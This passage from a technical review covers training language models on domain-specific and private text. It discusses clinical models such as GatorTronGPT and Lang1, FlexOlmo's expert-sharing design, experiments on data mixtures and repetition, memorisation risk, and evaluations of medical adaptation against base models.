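BloombergGPT's corpus contained little confidential text. Two research groups have trained generative models from scratch on public text mixed with clinical notes, which are confidential.

*A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes GatorTronGPT, a model from the University of Florida. Its corpus combined 82 billion words of clinical notes, written between 2011 and 2021 about some two million patients, with 195 billion words from the Pile, so the notes made up about 30% of the total. Token counts would be higher than these word counts. The team trained versions with 5 billion and 20 billion weights, and the larger took about 20 days on 560 GPUs.

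Peng and colleagues tested GatorTronGPT on six biomedical datasets. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a short learned prompt for each task. The larger version had the best F1 scores on all three relation-extraction datasets, including 0.500 on drug interactions, where BioGPT scored 0.408. Its results on medical questions were more mixed:

| Model | PubMedQA (%) | US medical licensing questions (%) | MedMCQA (%) |
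|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTronGPT, 5 billion weights | 75.8 | 40.2 | 35.8 |
| GatorTronGPT, 20 billion weights | 77.6 | 45.1 | 42.9 |
| BioGPT | 78.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Galactica, 120 billion weights | 77.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |

All six datasets are biomedical, so the study did not measure general ability. The only general GPT-type model in the comparison was the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-NeoX would have been a better match for the larger GatorTronGPT, since both have 20 billion weights and GPT-NeoX trained on the Pile, which supplied all of GatorTronGPT's general text. The two models differ in design and in how much text they trained on, but running both on ordinary reasoning and knowledge tests would have given a rough measure of how the clinical notes affected general ability.

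A second experiment in the study suggests that a hospital archive can teach a model less than its word count implies. Peng and colleagues used GatorTronGPT to generate artificial clinical notes and trained small encoders on them. An encoder trained on 5 billion words of generated notes performed about as well as, or better than, one of the same size trained on real text, mostly the 82 billion words from the Florida hospitals. The team suspects that real notes are highly repetitive. In samples of similar length, the generated notes contained about 40 million distinct words and the real ones under 5 million. Some of that variety may be noise, because the team set the generator to favour less likely words. If repetition is the explanation, clinical text that makes up 30% of the training data provides less new information than its share implies, but still uses 30% of the training computation.

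Two doctors also read 30 real and 30 generated passages and could not reliably tell them apart, but they found that the generated text generally lacked clinical logic.

Lang1, from New York University, was trained on a mixture with a much smaller share of domain-specific text. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, combined 80 billion tokens of patient records from the university's hospitals with 627 billion tokens of web text, so clinical text made up about 11% of the corpus. They trained versions with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The 1-billion version trained on up to 419 billion of the corpus's 707 billion tokens.

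Jiang and colleagues tested how well the model could use a patient's notes to predict death during the hospital stay, readmission within 30 days, length of stay, the burden of other illnesses, and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. They scored the predictions by AUROC. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 50%.

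Training on the records did not by itself teach Lang1 to make these predictions, and its scores stayed near or below chance throughout pretraining. General models also did poorly without fine-tuning, except at predicting death, where the best reached 94.2%. After fine-tuning on labelled cases, Lang1 with 1 billion weights beat two fine-tuned general models by 3.6 to 6.8 points. One was Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. The other had 70 billion weights, but Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Lang1 also beat much larger models without fine-tuning by up to 24 points, though that comparison mixes the effect of clinical pretraining with the effect of labelled examples.

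The comparison with Llama 3.2 is the most useful, because both models have the same number of weights and both were fine-tuned. Llama had trained on 9 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as Lang1. Lang1's advantage was clearest when there were few labelled cases. After fine-tuning on New York readmissions, Lang1 also outperformed Llama on records from a Boston hospital, 66.4% to 60.8%. A network of Lang1's design without pretraining, given the full set of labelled cases, scored about seven points below the pretrained Lang1 on readmission. Pretraining therefore helped, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the clinical tokens from that of the web text.

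There is little evidence about Lang1's general ability. The main results track accuracy during pretraining on two tests, the biomedical PubMedQA and a set of science questions called SciQ. Accuracy rose on both as the model trained on more text, which shows that its reading comprehension was improving. But Jiang and colleagues plotted only their own models, so the results don't show whether Lang1 ended up behind a general model of its size. Llama would be a poor substitute for that model because its training budget was far larger.

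Fine-tuning Lang1 on one hospital task could damage its performance on others, even though it had been pretrained on a broad mixture of text. After fine-tuning only to predict insurance refusals, its AUROC for predicting death fell from 56% to 30%, so it ranked patients worse than chance. Joint fine-tuning on all five tasks brought that score to 95% and kept the score for insurance refusals at 88%.

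### When the text cannot leave its owner

Training on a mixture of private and public text normally requires one developer to hold all of it. Some data owners can accept this, and commercial services such as Amazon's Nova Forge offer to blend a customer's data into the training of an existing family of models. Others cannot because of privacy law, contracts or commercial secrecy. For example, two hospitals may each have useful notes that neither can send to the other or to a model developer.

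Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, propose a way for such owners to contribute to one model by sharing trained weights and keeping the text. It uses a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks per layer, called experts, and a small component called a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The router computes a score for expert *i* by multiplying the token's internal representation, x, with a list of numbers belonging to that expert, r:

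score of expert i = rᵢ · x

The layer then adds the outputs of the highest-scoring experts, weighted by their scores. Developers normally train the experts and the router together, which would require pooling all the data. FlexOlmo replaces this joint training with the following steps.

1. A developer trains an ordinary model on public text and shares it with every data owner.
2. Each owner builds a model with two experts per layer, both starting as copies of the public model's feed-forward network. The owner freezes one copy, along with the attention part, and trains the other copy on its own text. Because the frozen expert takes part in every calculation, the new one learns to work alongside it.
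3. The owner also trains the router numbers for its own expert. Their starting values come from averaging numerical representations of some of the owner's documents, which makes the router more likely to send similar text to that expert. The router numbers for the public expert stay frozen.
4. The owners hand over their experts and router numbers, and the developer places them side by side in one model. No further training is necessary.
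5. The developer can then adjust the router on public text that resembles each owner's data. This step is optional and uses no private documents.

The fourth step is a problem because the router has been trained to choose between each private expert and the public one, but never between two private experts. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a small amount from each private expert's score, so the router chooses a private expert over the public one only if its original score is higher by more than that amount.

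The researchers tested the method with a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens of general web text. Seven other collections stood in for private data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit discussions. The researchers had access to all seven, and none was the archive of a real hospital or bank. Each expert trained for 50 billion tokens. The finished model had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion of them at a time.

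For comparison, the team also continued ordinary pretraining of the whole public model on each collection separately. The table shows average scores, in percent, for two of these specialist models, the public model, and FlexOlmo.

| Tests | Public model | Mathematics specialist | Code specialist | FlexOlmo, no router adjustment | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense and basic science (9 tests) | 68.7 | 62.5 | 40.5 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
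| Reading and factual answers (5 tests) | 58.8 | 44.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 59.8 |
| MMLU | 55.9 | 50.6 | 29.5 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 35.7 | 45.6 | 38.1 | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Mathematics (2 tests) | 8.2 | 53.1 | 6.0 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Coding (4 tests) | 1.1 | 15.8 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 42.6 | 45.1 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Poem writing | 47.8 | 28.0 | 28.2 | 60.1 | 62.2 |

The single-domain specialists improved in their own field but did much worse elsewhere, and the code specialist's MMLU score fell almost to the level of guessing. FlexOlmo kept most of the gains in mathematics and code and improved on the public model in every row. The improvements were large where the private collections contained material that the public text lacked, and small on the tests of common sense, reading and factual answers. The optional router adjustment mattered for general ability, because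 without it FlexOlmo scored 5.6 points below the public model on reading and factual answers.

Across all the tests, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 and the public model 42.4, a relative gain of 24%. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 41%, which does not match these averages. The best existing method for combining separately trained models, averaging their predictions, scored 47.6.

FlexOlmo's performance depended heavily on training the new experts alongside the frozen public one. In a smaller trial with mathematics, educational text and code, it averaged 46.7 before any router adjustment. When Shi and colleagues trained each expert alone instead, the average fell to 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

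In the same trial, the team trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model on the pooled text to measure how much performance was lost by keeping the data apart. With the same amount of computation as FlexOlmo, the pooled model could cover only half the data and averaged 46.3, while FlexOlmo with router adjustment averaged 47.8. With twice the computation and all the data, the pooled model averaged 51.5. It also led on MMLU, by 63.1 to 59.9. An owner that could legally pool its text and pay for the extra training would do better, but only by a few points.

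FlexOlmo had several times as many weights as the public model and additional training, so the two models are not closely matched. In a later, more closely matched comparison, Shi and colleagues started from a stronger public model trained on 4 trillion tokens and added experts for mathematics and code. They compared the result with OLMo 2, a released model trained further from the same starting point with the same amount of additional computation. FlexOlmo scored 65.2 on MMLU and OLMo 2 scored 63.7. The two tied on common sense and basic science, and FlexOlmo led by 8.4 points on mathematics and 5.6 on coding. FlexOlmo takes 2.5 times as much computation to run, so part of its advantage comes from the larger network.

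With this design, if an owner's permission expires, deleting their expert and its router numbers removes everything the model learned from their text. When the team deleted the news expert, the model got worse at news writing, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Private text can't be removed this way from BloombergGPT or the clinical models, because it influenced every weight.

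### Private text that the model can repeat

A model trained on private text may memorise passages and reproduce them for anyone who supplies the opening words, a risk that tests of general ability do not measure. Wu and colleagues gave this risk as a reason for not releasing BloombergGPT, since access to the weights might give access to Bloomberg's archive. As a result, outsiders cannot run the model on newer tests of general ability or repeat the 2023 comparisons with stronger general models.

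Before training, Peng and colleagues used software to replace patients' names, dates, locations and other identifying information with placeholders. The software caught 99.76% of such details in a test set of annotated notes. The full collection held about 290 million notes, so if each had contained just one identifying detail, around 700,000 would have remained in the training text at that rate. The team did not measure whether GatorTronGPT can reproduce such details, and recommended that later studies do so. Using generated notes does not remove the problem either, because they may still closely resemble the records they are based on.

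Shi and colleagues tested whether text from the mathematics collection could be extracted from the models. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents and had it write ten continuations of each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original text. The public model, which had never trained on the collection, produced a match for 0.1% of the documents, probably because some openings have only one natural continuation. The rate was 1.6% for the mathematics specialist and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert included. A model that the team had deliberately overtrained on a small dataset reached 60%, so the test can detect severe memorisation.

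The mathematics collection was the smallest of the seven, and its expert was trained on the text three times, so Shi and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for the other experts. A news publisher may accept a rate of 0.7%, but a hospital may not, because a single reproduced note could expose a patient. For sensitive text, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one document can affect the weights, usually by adding random noise to the updates. Each owner could apply it to its own expert without involving the others, but the FlexOlmo scores come from experts trained without it.

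## How much domain text to include, and when

Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on a mixture that was half financial text and tried no other mixture, so its results don't show whether a smaller share would have worked as well. Researchers have since trained the same small model repeatedly, changing only the amount of domain text, how often that text repeats, or when in training it appears. These models are far smaller than BloombergGPT, but most of the experiments include a matched general model for comparison, which Bloomberg did not train.

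### A few percent from the start

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* is the most direct of these experiments. It comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in finding that pretraining data matters. The comparison is still fair because it uses matched general models.

In its 200-billion-token runs, the team pretrained models with 1 billion weights on general text from the open Dolma collection, with domain text making up 0, 0.1, 1, 2 or 5% of the mix. The domains were chemistry, formal mathematical proofs, and symbolic music (tunes written as letters and numbers), with about 300 million tokens each. The team then fine-tuned every model on the domain text alone until held-out domain loss stopped improving, so the models differed only in how much domain text their pretraining included.

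A dataset this small has to repeat to fill its share:

passes over the data = (training tokens × mixture share) / domain tokens

At a 5% share, the run draws 10 billion tokens from the domain dataset, which gives the 33 passes mentioned earlier. A 1% share gives about 7 passes, and at 0.1% the run ends before completing one.

The table shows the gains after fine-tuning, compared with models that had no domain text in pretraining.

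| Domain | Fall in held-out domain loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Formal proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

For music, a model with domain text in its pretraining needed only about 114 billion tokens to match the general model at 200 billion. For proofs, a model pretrained with domain text also beat a general model three times its size. Seemingly small reductions in loss brought gains of up to 6 percentage points on a multiple-choice version of the MATH benchmark and up to 4 points on music theory questions.

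Chemistry gained least, probably because general text already contains a lot of it. DatologyAI tested this explanation with English-to-Japanese translation. It included translated sentence pairs in the pretraining data of small models and varied the share of ordinary Japanese text in that data. As this share fell from 10% to 0.1%, the gain from including the pairs early rose from about 2% to about 5%. Fields that the web covers well, such as medicine, should therefore gain less from this method than fields with their own notation.

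Domain shares of up to 5% left general loss almost unchanged at the end of pretraining. A 5% share still leaves 190 billion general tokens, and the last 10 billion would have added little by that stage of training. At a 10% share, general loss was noticeably worse.

Fine-tuning then widened the early mixture's advantage. A model first trained on chemistry during fine-tuning starts with a high chemistry loss and needs large weight changes, which damage its predictions on general text. The changes are smaller if the model has already been trained on some chemistry. In the chemistry runs, models with larger shares of chemistry text finished with lower loss on both chemistry and general text.

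Replay is the usual remedy for forgetting, so the team also mixed 10% or 20% general text into the fine-tuning on music. Using 10% replay helped the models with no music in their pretraining, but they still predicted music worse than models that had trained on it early and used no replay. This comparison covers only music loss, so it does not show whether replay would have protected general ability equally well.

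The evidence about general ability is also limited because DatologyAI measured it as loss on Dolma text, which can miss damage to instruction following, and none of these models had been instruction-tuned.

### How many times the same text can repeat

A model with 1 billion weights can overfit a 300-million-token dataset, memorising passages while its loss on held-out text rises. In DatologyAI's fine-tuning runs, held-out loss began to rise after about five passes through the domain text. In pretraining, the models made 33 passes without overfitting, because general text filled at least 95% of every batch and training on it counteracted memorisation.

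The tolerance has limits. The team cut the music dataset to 30 million and 3 million tokens and repeated the experiment. In short runs of 40 billion tokens, early mixing still helped at every size. Beyond 120 billion tokens, the gain shrank for the smaller datasets and sometimes became a loss. Even a 0.1% share of 200 billion tokens means about 67 passes over a 3-million-token dataset.

For the 30-million-token dataset, training on general text for 180 billion tokens and then adding the music at a 1% share of the last 20 billion worked better. That schedule makes about 7 passes over the dataset. The model still overfitted on the 3-million-token dataset. DatologyAI's own advice to add domain text as early as possible therefore holds for hundreds of millions of tokens but not for an archive of a few million.

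The team describes these results with a formula that splits held-out domain loss into two parts. In the formula, T is the number of training tokens so far.

held-out loss = training loss + gap

training loss = A × T^b + C, where b is negative

gap = G × T^g, where g is between 0 and 1

The training loss falls quickly at first and then slowly, while the gap between training and held-out loss keeps growing. The held-out loss therefore falls until the gap grows faster than the training loss falls, and then it rises. A larger share of domain text speeds up both the fall in training loss and the growth of the gap, so the best share depends on the length of the run. For music, 10% was best for runs shorter than about 30 billion tokens, and 2% was best for runs longer than about 240 billion. Fitted only to runs with shares up to 5%, the formula correctly predicted that a 10% run would start to overfit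 at around 70 billion tokens, or about 23 passes through the domain text.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple, 2026) reached similar conclusions from more than 2,000 runs. Its models, which had 101 to 805 million weights, were trained on a scarce source, such as German text or mathematical web pages, mixed with unlimited general text. The number of passes over the scarce source predicted when overfitting began, while the same share of the mixture could be safe or harmful depending on the size of that source. The best number of passes rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, whereas earlier work on repeating an entire training set had suggested a limit of about four.

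Their explanation is that repeated text loses value while fresh general text does not. They estimate how much fresh domain text the repeated text is worth:

effective domain tokens = D × (1 + ρ), where ρ = k × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1)/k))

D is the size of the domain dataset and k is a number fitted to the experiments. If k were 10 (an invented value), 10 passes would be worth about 7 passes of fresh text and 20 passes about 9.5. The general tokens in the mixture count in full, so the total keeps growing and the model keeps learning after more passes over the domain text add little.

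Larger models overfitted sooner in these runs but still reached a lower domain loss. Relaxing the definition of the domain also helped. When the Apple team treated "high-quality web pages" as the scarce domain, a 30-billion-token run reached a loss of 2.33 using a broad slice of good pages, compared with 2.80 when repeating only the top 1%. A hospital with few ideal documents may do better to add somewhat less ideal ones than to repeat the best.

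A later study, *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), found that repetition stops helping much sooner. It gave larger models proportionally more training tokens, as developers do in practice, and held-out loss was lowest after 3 to 4 passes over medical or Wikipedia text, 4 to 5 over code and 5 to 6 over mathematics. The best number of passes was higher for fields that the model could predict well.

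The size of the domain dataset probably explains much of the disagreement. In this study, the unique domain text equalled at least 2.5% of the whole run, so 15 passes would have taken up at least 37.5% of training. In the Apple runs with 50 million German tokens, the best number of passes took up between 1.9% and 9.5%. A dataset that is tiny compared with the run can repeat many times and still be a small part of each batch.

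Both studies chose the best number of passes by domain loss, which doesn't measure harm to performance elsewhere. To measure that harm, Li, Gu and colleagues fixed the share of mathematics in the mixture and replaced fresh mathematical text with the same passages repeated two or four times. Loss on scientific papers and news hardly changed, so repetition itself did little harm outside mathematics. However, the experiment deliberately held the amount of web text constant, so it doesn't measure the effect of displacing web text with a larger share of mathematics.

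Repeating general text does more harm. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), a model with 344 million weights that spent 10% of its computation on repeated documents could end up with the same loss as a model trained without repetition on only 67% of the computation. This was the result for the most harmful number of repeats, in a filtered collection of educational web pages where the repeated documents were of the same kind as the rest. It may not apply to medical notes repeated within web text, but it is a reason to remove accidental duplicates from the general part of the mixture.

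### Early or late

DatologyAI compared early mixing with fine-tuning at the end. Many developers now use an intermediate method called midtraining, which adds specialised text to the general mixture partway through pretraining. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, studied midtraining in models of 70 million to 1 billion weights, each trained on 128 billion tokens. They trained the models on web text first, then mixed in code, mathematics or other material. They then fine-tuned the models on small task datasets and measured the loss on the task and on held-out web text.

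The largest model did better on both the later task and web text when its pretraining mixture included specialised text that matched the task. With 12% mathematics in the mixture, its loss on school mathematics problems after fine-tuning was 0.851, against 0.942 for an otherwise identical model pretrained only on web text. Its loss on web text, a measure of general ability, was also lower, at 3.018 against 3.134. By contrast, mixing in 20% code before fine-tuning on science questions raised both losses slightly.

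Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on web text and then switched entirely to specialised text. For code, the mixed runs used 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards, and the switched runs used only code from 83 billion tokens onwards. If both continued to the end of pretraining, the switched models trained on about 45 billion tokens of code and the mixed models on about 23 billion. The mixed models still had lower loss on code after fine-tuning, and they forgot less web text.

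Their mathematical argument for this result gives an upper limit on how much general loss can rise in fine-tuning. The limit has two terms. The first grows when the updates that improve the new task make general text harder to predict, and the second grows with the gap between the model's starting loss on the new task and the lowest loss it could reach. Earlier exposure shrinks the second term, much as DatologyAI suggested for chemistry.

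Timing also affects how much domain text a model can use. Models could use a high share of code if it was introduced early but needed a lower share if it was introduced late, and raising the share did not make up for a late start. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model's weights become harder to redirect as training goes on.

Late additions can still improve a specialist. Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, started from a model with 7 billion weights that had already trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. They continued for between 2 and 75 billion tokens, while lowering the learning rate to zero. In each batch, 10% of the examples came from a medical or mathematical source and 90% from the original general mixture. For every run length, they trained a twin on the general mixture alone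 and defined the value of a source as the difference between the two:

value of a source = score of the general run − score of the run with the source

The main metric was the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities for the possible answers are from the correct answer. A lower score is better, so a source that lowers it has a positive value.

The ranking of sources depended on the length of the training run. For medicine, web pages that another language model had rewritten as textbook prose and questions did best in short runs, while real web pages chosen by a quality filter did best in long ones. The rewritten pages were less varied, and their benefit ran out. A test with a small sample would therefore have picked the wrong source for a long run. The researchers estimate that generating 100 billion synthetic tokens could cost $500,000 to $1 million.

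Some apparent medical gains came from the model learning the exam format. When the team converted unrelated Wikipedia articles into exam-style questions and trained on those, scores rose on multiple-choice medical questions. Scores did not rise when the team instead measured which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

The researchers chose the 10% share because it worked best on medical questions, and they tested the models only on medicine and mathematics. The design limits displacement, since even the longest run used 7.5 billion domain tokens, less than 1% of all the text the model had trained on. However, it does not rule out forgetting, because those tokens came at the end of training.

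### Selecting text to match a test

A developer can also specialise a model by filtering the general corpus, without adding outside text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from Apple, describes a method that starts with a benchmark's training questions. The team converted these questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their content, and ranked the documents by similarity to the closest question. They then trained a small classifier to recognise high-ranking documents and used it to select the top 10% of a 24-trillion-token web collection.

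The team then trained models with 7 billion weights on 140 billion tokens each. Some models used text selected for a single benchmark, and one used text selected for ten benchmarks together. The table gives percentage scores for four of the ten: MMLU; TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions; HellaSwag, where the model picks how an everyday scene continues; and WinoGrande, where it picks what an ambiguous word refers to.

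| Text selected for | MMLU | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 50.8 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 15.6 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| WinoGrande | 27.7 | 21.7 | 59.8 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9 | 40.4 | 59.9 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

Each of these narrow models did best on its own test, but some did very badly on others. The models selected for HellaSwag and WinoGrande scored little above guessing on MMLU. Selecting for all ten tests gave slightly lower scores on each test than the narrow model for that test, but the highest average. The model trained on unfiltered web text averaged 56.0.

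Displacement is most severe in these models because selected text entirely replaced the general mixture. Selecting web pages that resembled scientific papers on arXiv similarly lowered the average to 52.6, and selecting pages that resembled code on GitHub lowered it to 52.3.

A larger experiment suggests that ten varied tests are not broad enough to stand for general ability, and that the breadth of the tests used to select data matters more than the filtering itself. With 1.4 trillion training tokens, a model whose data was selected for the ten tests scored 66.5 on them, compared with 64.8 for a model trained on a standard quality-filtered collection. On 39 other tests, it scored 44.2 and the standard model scored 46.3. A third model, whose data was selected for the 39 tests, scored 46.4 on them, barely more than the standard model, and did about as well as it on the first ten.

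The harm from narrowing the data also grew with scale. According to the team's fitted curves, the best selection was about the top 3% of web text for small training runs and the top 30% for runs with a thousand times as much computation. A larger model learns what it can from a narrow selection and then needs more varied text.

### Splitting one general model into several

Instead of finding one mixture that suits every field, a developer can train a general model for part of the budget and then copy it, specialising each copy separately. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* tests this on 16 groups of web documents, sorted by subject. For a question, a router compares its text with the 16 groups and sends it to the model for the closest one. The total cost is

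total tokens = shared tokens + 16 × tokens per specialist

Each token in the shared stage trains all 16 models, so splitting too early leaves every specialist without general knowledge. Each token in the second stage trains only one model, and splitting too late leaves too few of them to specialise. For models with 1.3 billion weights and a budget of 720 billion tokens, the fitted law gave an optimal shared stage of 340 billion tokens, which left 380 billion, or about 24 billion per specialist. At two model sizes, the split models beat a single model trained on the full budget by 1.5 to 2% on eight common knowledge and reasoning tests. Specialists trained from scratch without a shared stage did much worse.

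A small memory test illustrates why the split helps. The Apple team trained tiny models on two lists of invented names and phone numbers. When the lists were identical, longer joint training was always better. When the lists differed and the training budget was tight, one model could not memorize both, and two copies with a short shared training stage stored more in total.

The gain comes from using all the specialists together, which takes 16 times the storage of a single model. Keeping only seven of the 16 specialists lowered accuracy by about one point, and keeping only two lowered it by up to three. A company that keeps only one specialist cannot expect the general scores reported for the whole collection. The experiment provides little evidence of how well any single model answers questions outside its field, because the router normally sends those questions to other specialists.

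### The trade-off under a fixed budget

In all these designs, domain text displaces general text when the token budget is fixed. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much the result depends on how the text is arranged, even when the amounts are identical. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge text and 3.75 billion of mathematics, and tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

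| Arrangement of the same tokens | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.5 | 36.6 |
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.8 | 0.8 |
| Mixed throughout | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Mixed throughout, with mathematical errors counted double | 32.3 | 38.6 |

Performance fell in whichever subject came first. Mathematical skill almost disappeared when knowledge text came last, and mixing the two gave results in between. The results in the last row are better than those from both stages and from the plain mixture, with no extra mathematical text.

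The improvement is possible because a mixture share normally controls both how much mathematics the model sees and how strongly mathematical errors change the weights. Doubling the loss on mathematical text makes those errors count for more without changing the amount of mathematics, so the developer can improve mathematical skill without displacing more general text. The team also devised a rule that adjusts the weighting automatically during training. In a run of 240 billion tokens, with one-sixteenth each of mathematics and code, the rule raised GSM8K from 29.7 to 46.8 and MMLU from 34.1 to 35.0. The MMLU scores are low, and the differences between them are small and come from single runs, so they are better evidence that knowledge did not suffer than that it improved.

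The size of the model affects the trade-off too. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, treat a model's weights as a limited capacity that subjects compete for during training. They trained models of three sizes on one fixed mixture of mathematics and knowledge text. Moving from the smallest to the largest model cut mathematics loss 2.4 times as much as moving to the middle one, but cut knowledge loss 4.3 times as much. The extra capacity did not divide evenly. Their formula for the loss has one term for each type of content:

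loss = C + sum of K / (share^α × model size^β)

A model does worse on a kind of text when that text makes up a small share of its training mixture, but this penalty shrinks as the model gets bigger. A mixture tuned on a small model is therefore not the best one for a large model. Giving general text a smaller share should hurt small models most, and hospitals and banks often prefer small models because they can run them locally.

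Domain text can also make up too small a share of the training mixture for a model to learn from it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt thresholds in mixture share and model size, below which a model fails to learn facts from a knowledge-dense source even with further training. This makes scarce domain text harder to use in very long runs, where its share shrinks unless it is repeated. Most formulas for choosing mixtures ignore this scarcity. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts loss from the domain shares and the computing budget, but assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text in every domain.

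The effect of displacing general text was too small to detect when domain text made up a few percent of a long, otherwise general run. It was visible in DatologyAI's general loss at 10%, and it was severe when narrow text replaced the general mixture entirely. Half of BloombergGPT's mixture was financial text, far more than the share at which these experiments found a negligible effect.

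## Whether specialised models are better in their own field

Giving up some general ability makes sense only if a model gets better at its own field. Many published specialised models improved very little or not at all. The gains are more convincing where the base model was weak on the field's text, and where developers did much more than train briefly on research papers.

The base model is the easiest one for a specialised model to outperform, because the specialised model has had the same training and more. If the specialised model does no better in its field, the extra training has not helped it there.

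### Ten medical models and their base models

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten medical models with their base models on 22 text datasets. The models had between 7 and 70 billion weights. Most had been trained further on PubMed articles, and some of these also on exam questions or conversations. Some of the datasets test medical knowledge in the style of licensing exams. Eight use real clinical notes, with questions such as whether a patient has asthma or what an abbreviation stands for.

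A model's score can change a lot with trivial details of the prompt, and the best prompt for one model is rarely the best for another. Jeong and colleagues therefore chose a prompt for each model separately. When the prompt included worked examples, they tried 11 formats with 10 sets of three examples and kept whichever of the 110 combinations did best on separate validation questions. To allow for chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a difference between two models as a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of the resampled differences lay on one side of zero.

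The table shows the percentage of model-dataset pairings in which the medical model did significantly better or worse than its base model.

| Tests | Setting | Medical model better | No significant difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Medical knowledge | After fine-tuning | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
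| Clinical notes | No examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Clinical notes | After fine-tuning | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

The worst result, on clinical notes with three examples, comes from only three datasets, because the notes in the other five were too long to fit alongside examples. Across 30 comparisons (ten models on three datasets), the medical models won 8, tied 5 and lost 17.

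Some of the medical models' losses came from the form of their answers. When the researchers forced every model to choose one of the answer letters, the medical models' loss rate with three examples fell from 38.2% to 14.6% on medical knowledge and from 56.7% to 43.3% on clinical notes. Their win rate hardly changed on medical knowledge and rose to 33.3% on clinical notes. The medical models had therefore lost some of their ability to answer in the expected format, much as Padmanabhan and colleagues found that models followed instructions less well after training on raw documents.

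Fine-tuning gave the medical models their best results. On medical knowledge, they never did significantly worse than their base models, and they did better in more than half the comparisons. But the average gain was only 1.6 percentage points, and on clinical notes the two groups performed almost the same. Clinical notes are full of jargon and grammatical errors and look little like research articles, so further training on PubMed may not help much with them. General models may also have already learned much of PubMed's content, since common general training datasets, such as the Pile, include PubMed material.

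### Why earlier papers found larger gains

Developers of these medical models had usually reported clear improvements. Jeong and colleagues looked at the nine papers describing the models in their study, including two on models that also handle images. Three of the nine had not compared the new model with its base model, and none had tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

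The researchers then repeated their evaluation with looser methods. They tuned the prompt for the medical model only, gave the same prompt to the base model, and counted any difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. Without worked examples, the share of wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on medical knowledge and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes.

Changing only the prompt could reverse a conclusion. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel, a medical model with 70 billion weights, won none of its comparisons on medical knowledge and lost 36.4%. With a prompt tuned only for Clinical Camel, the model won 54.5% and lost none. On one set of exam questions, the prompts that worked best for the two models differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer", apart from the choice of examples.

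The study tested only base models from 2023 and 2024. It also used only questions with fixed answers, so it does not show whether medical training helps a model write discharge instructions or advise a patient. Its medical models trained mostly on public English text, which is the text most likely to be in general models' training data already.

### Law, medicine and accounting in Portuguese

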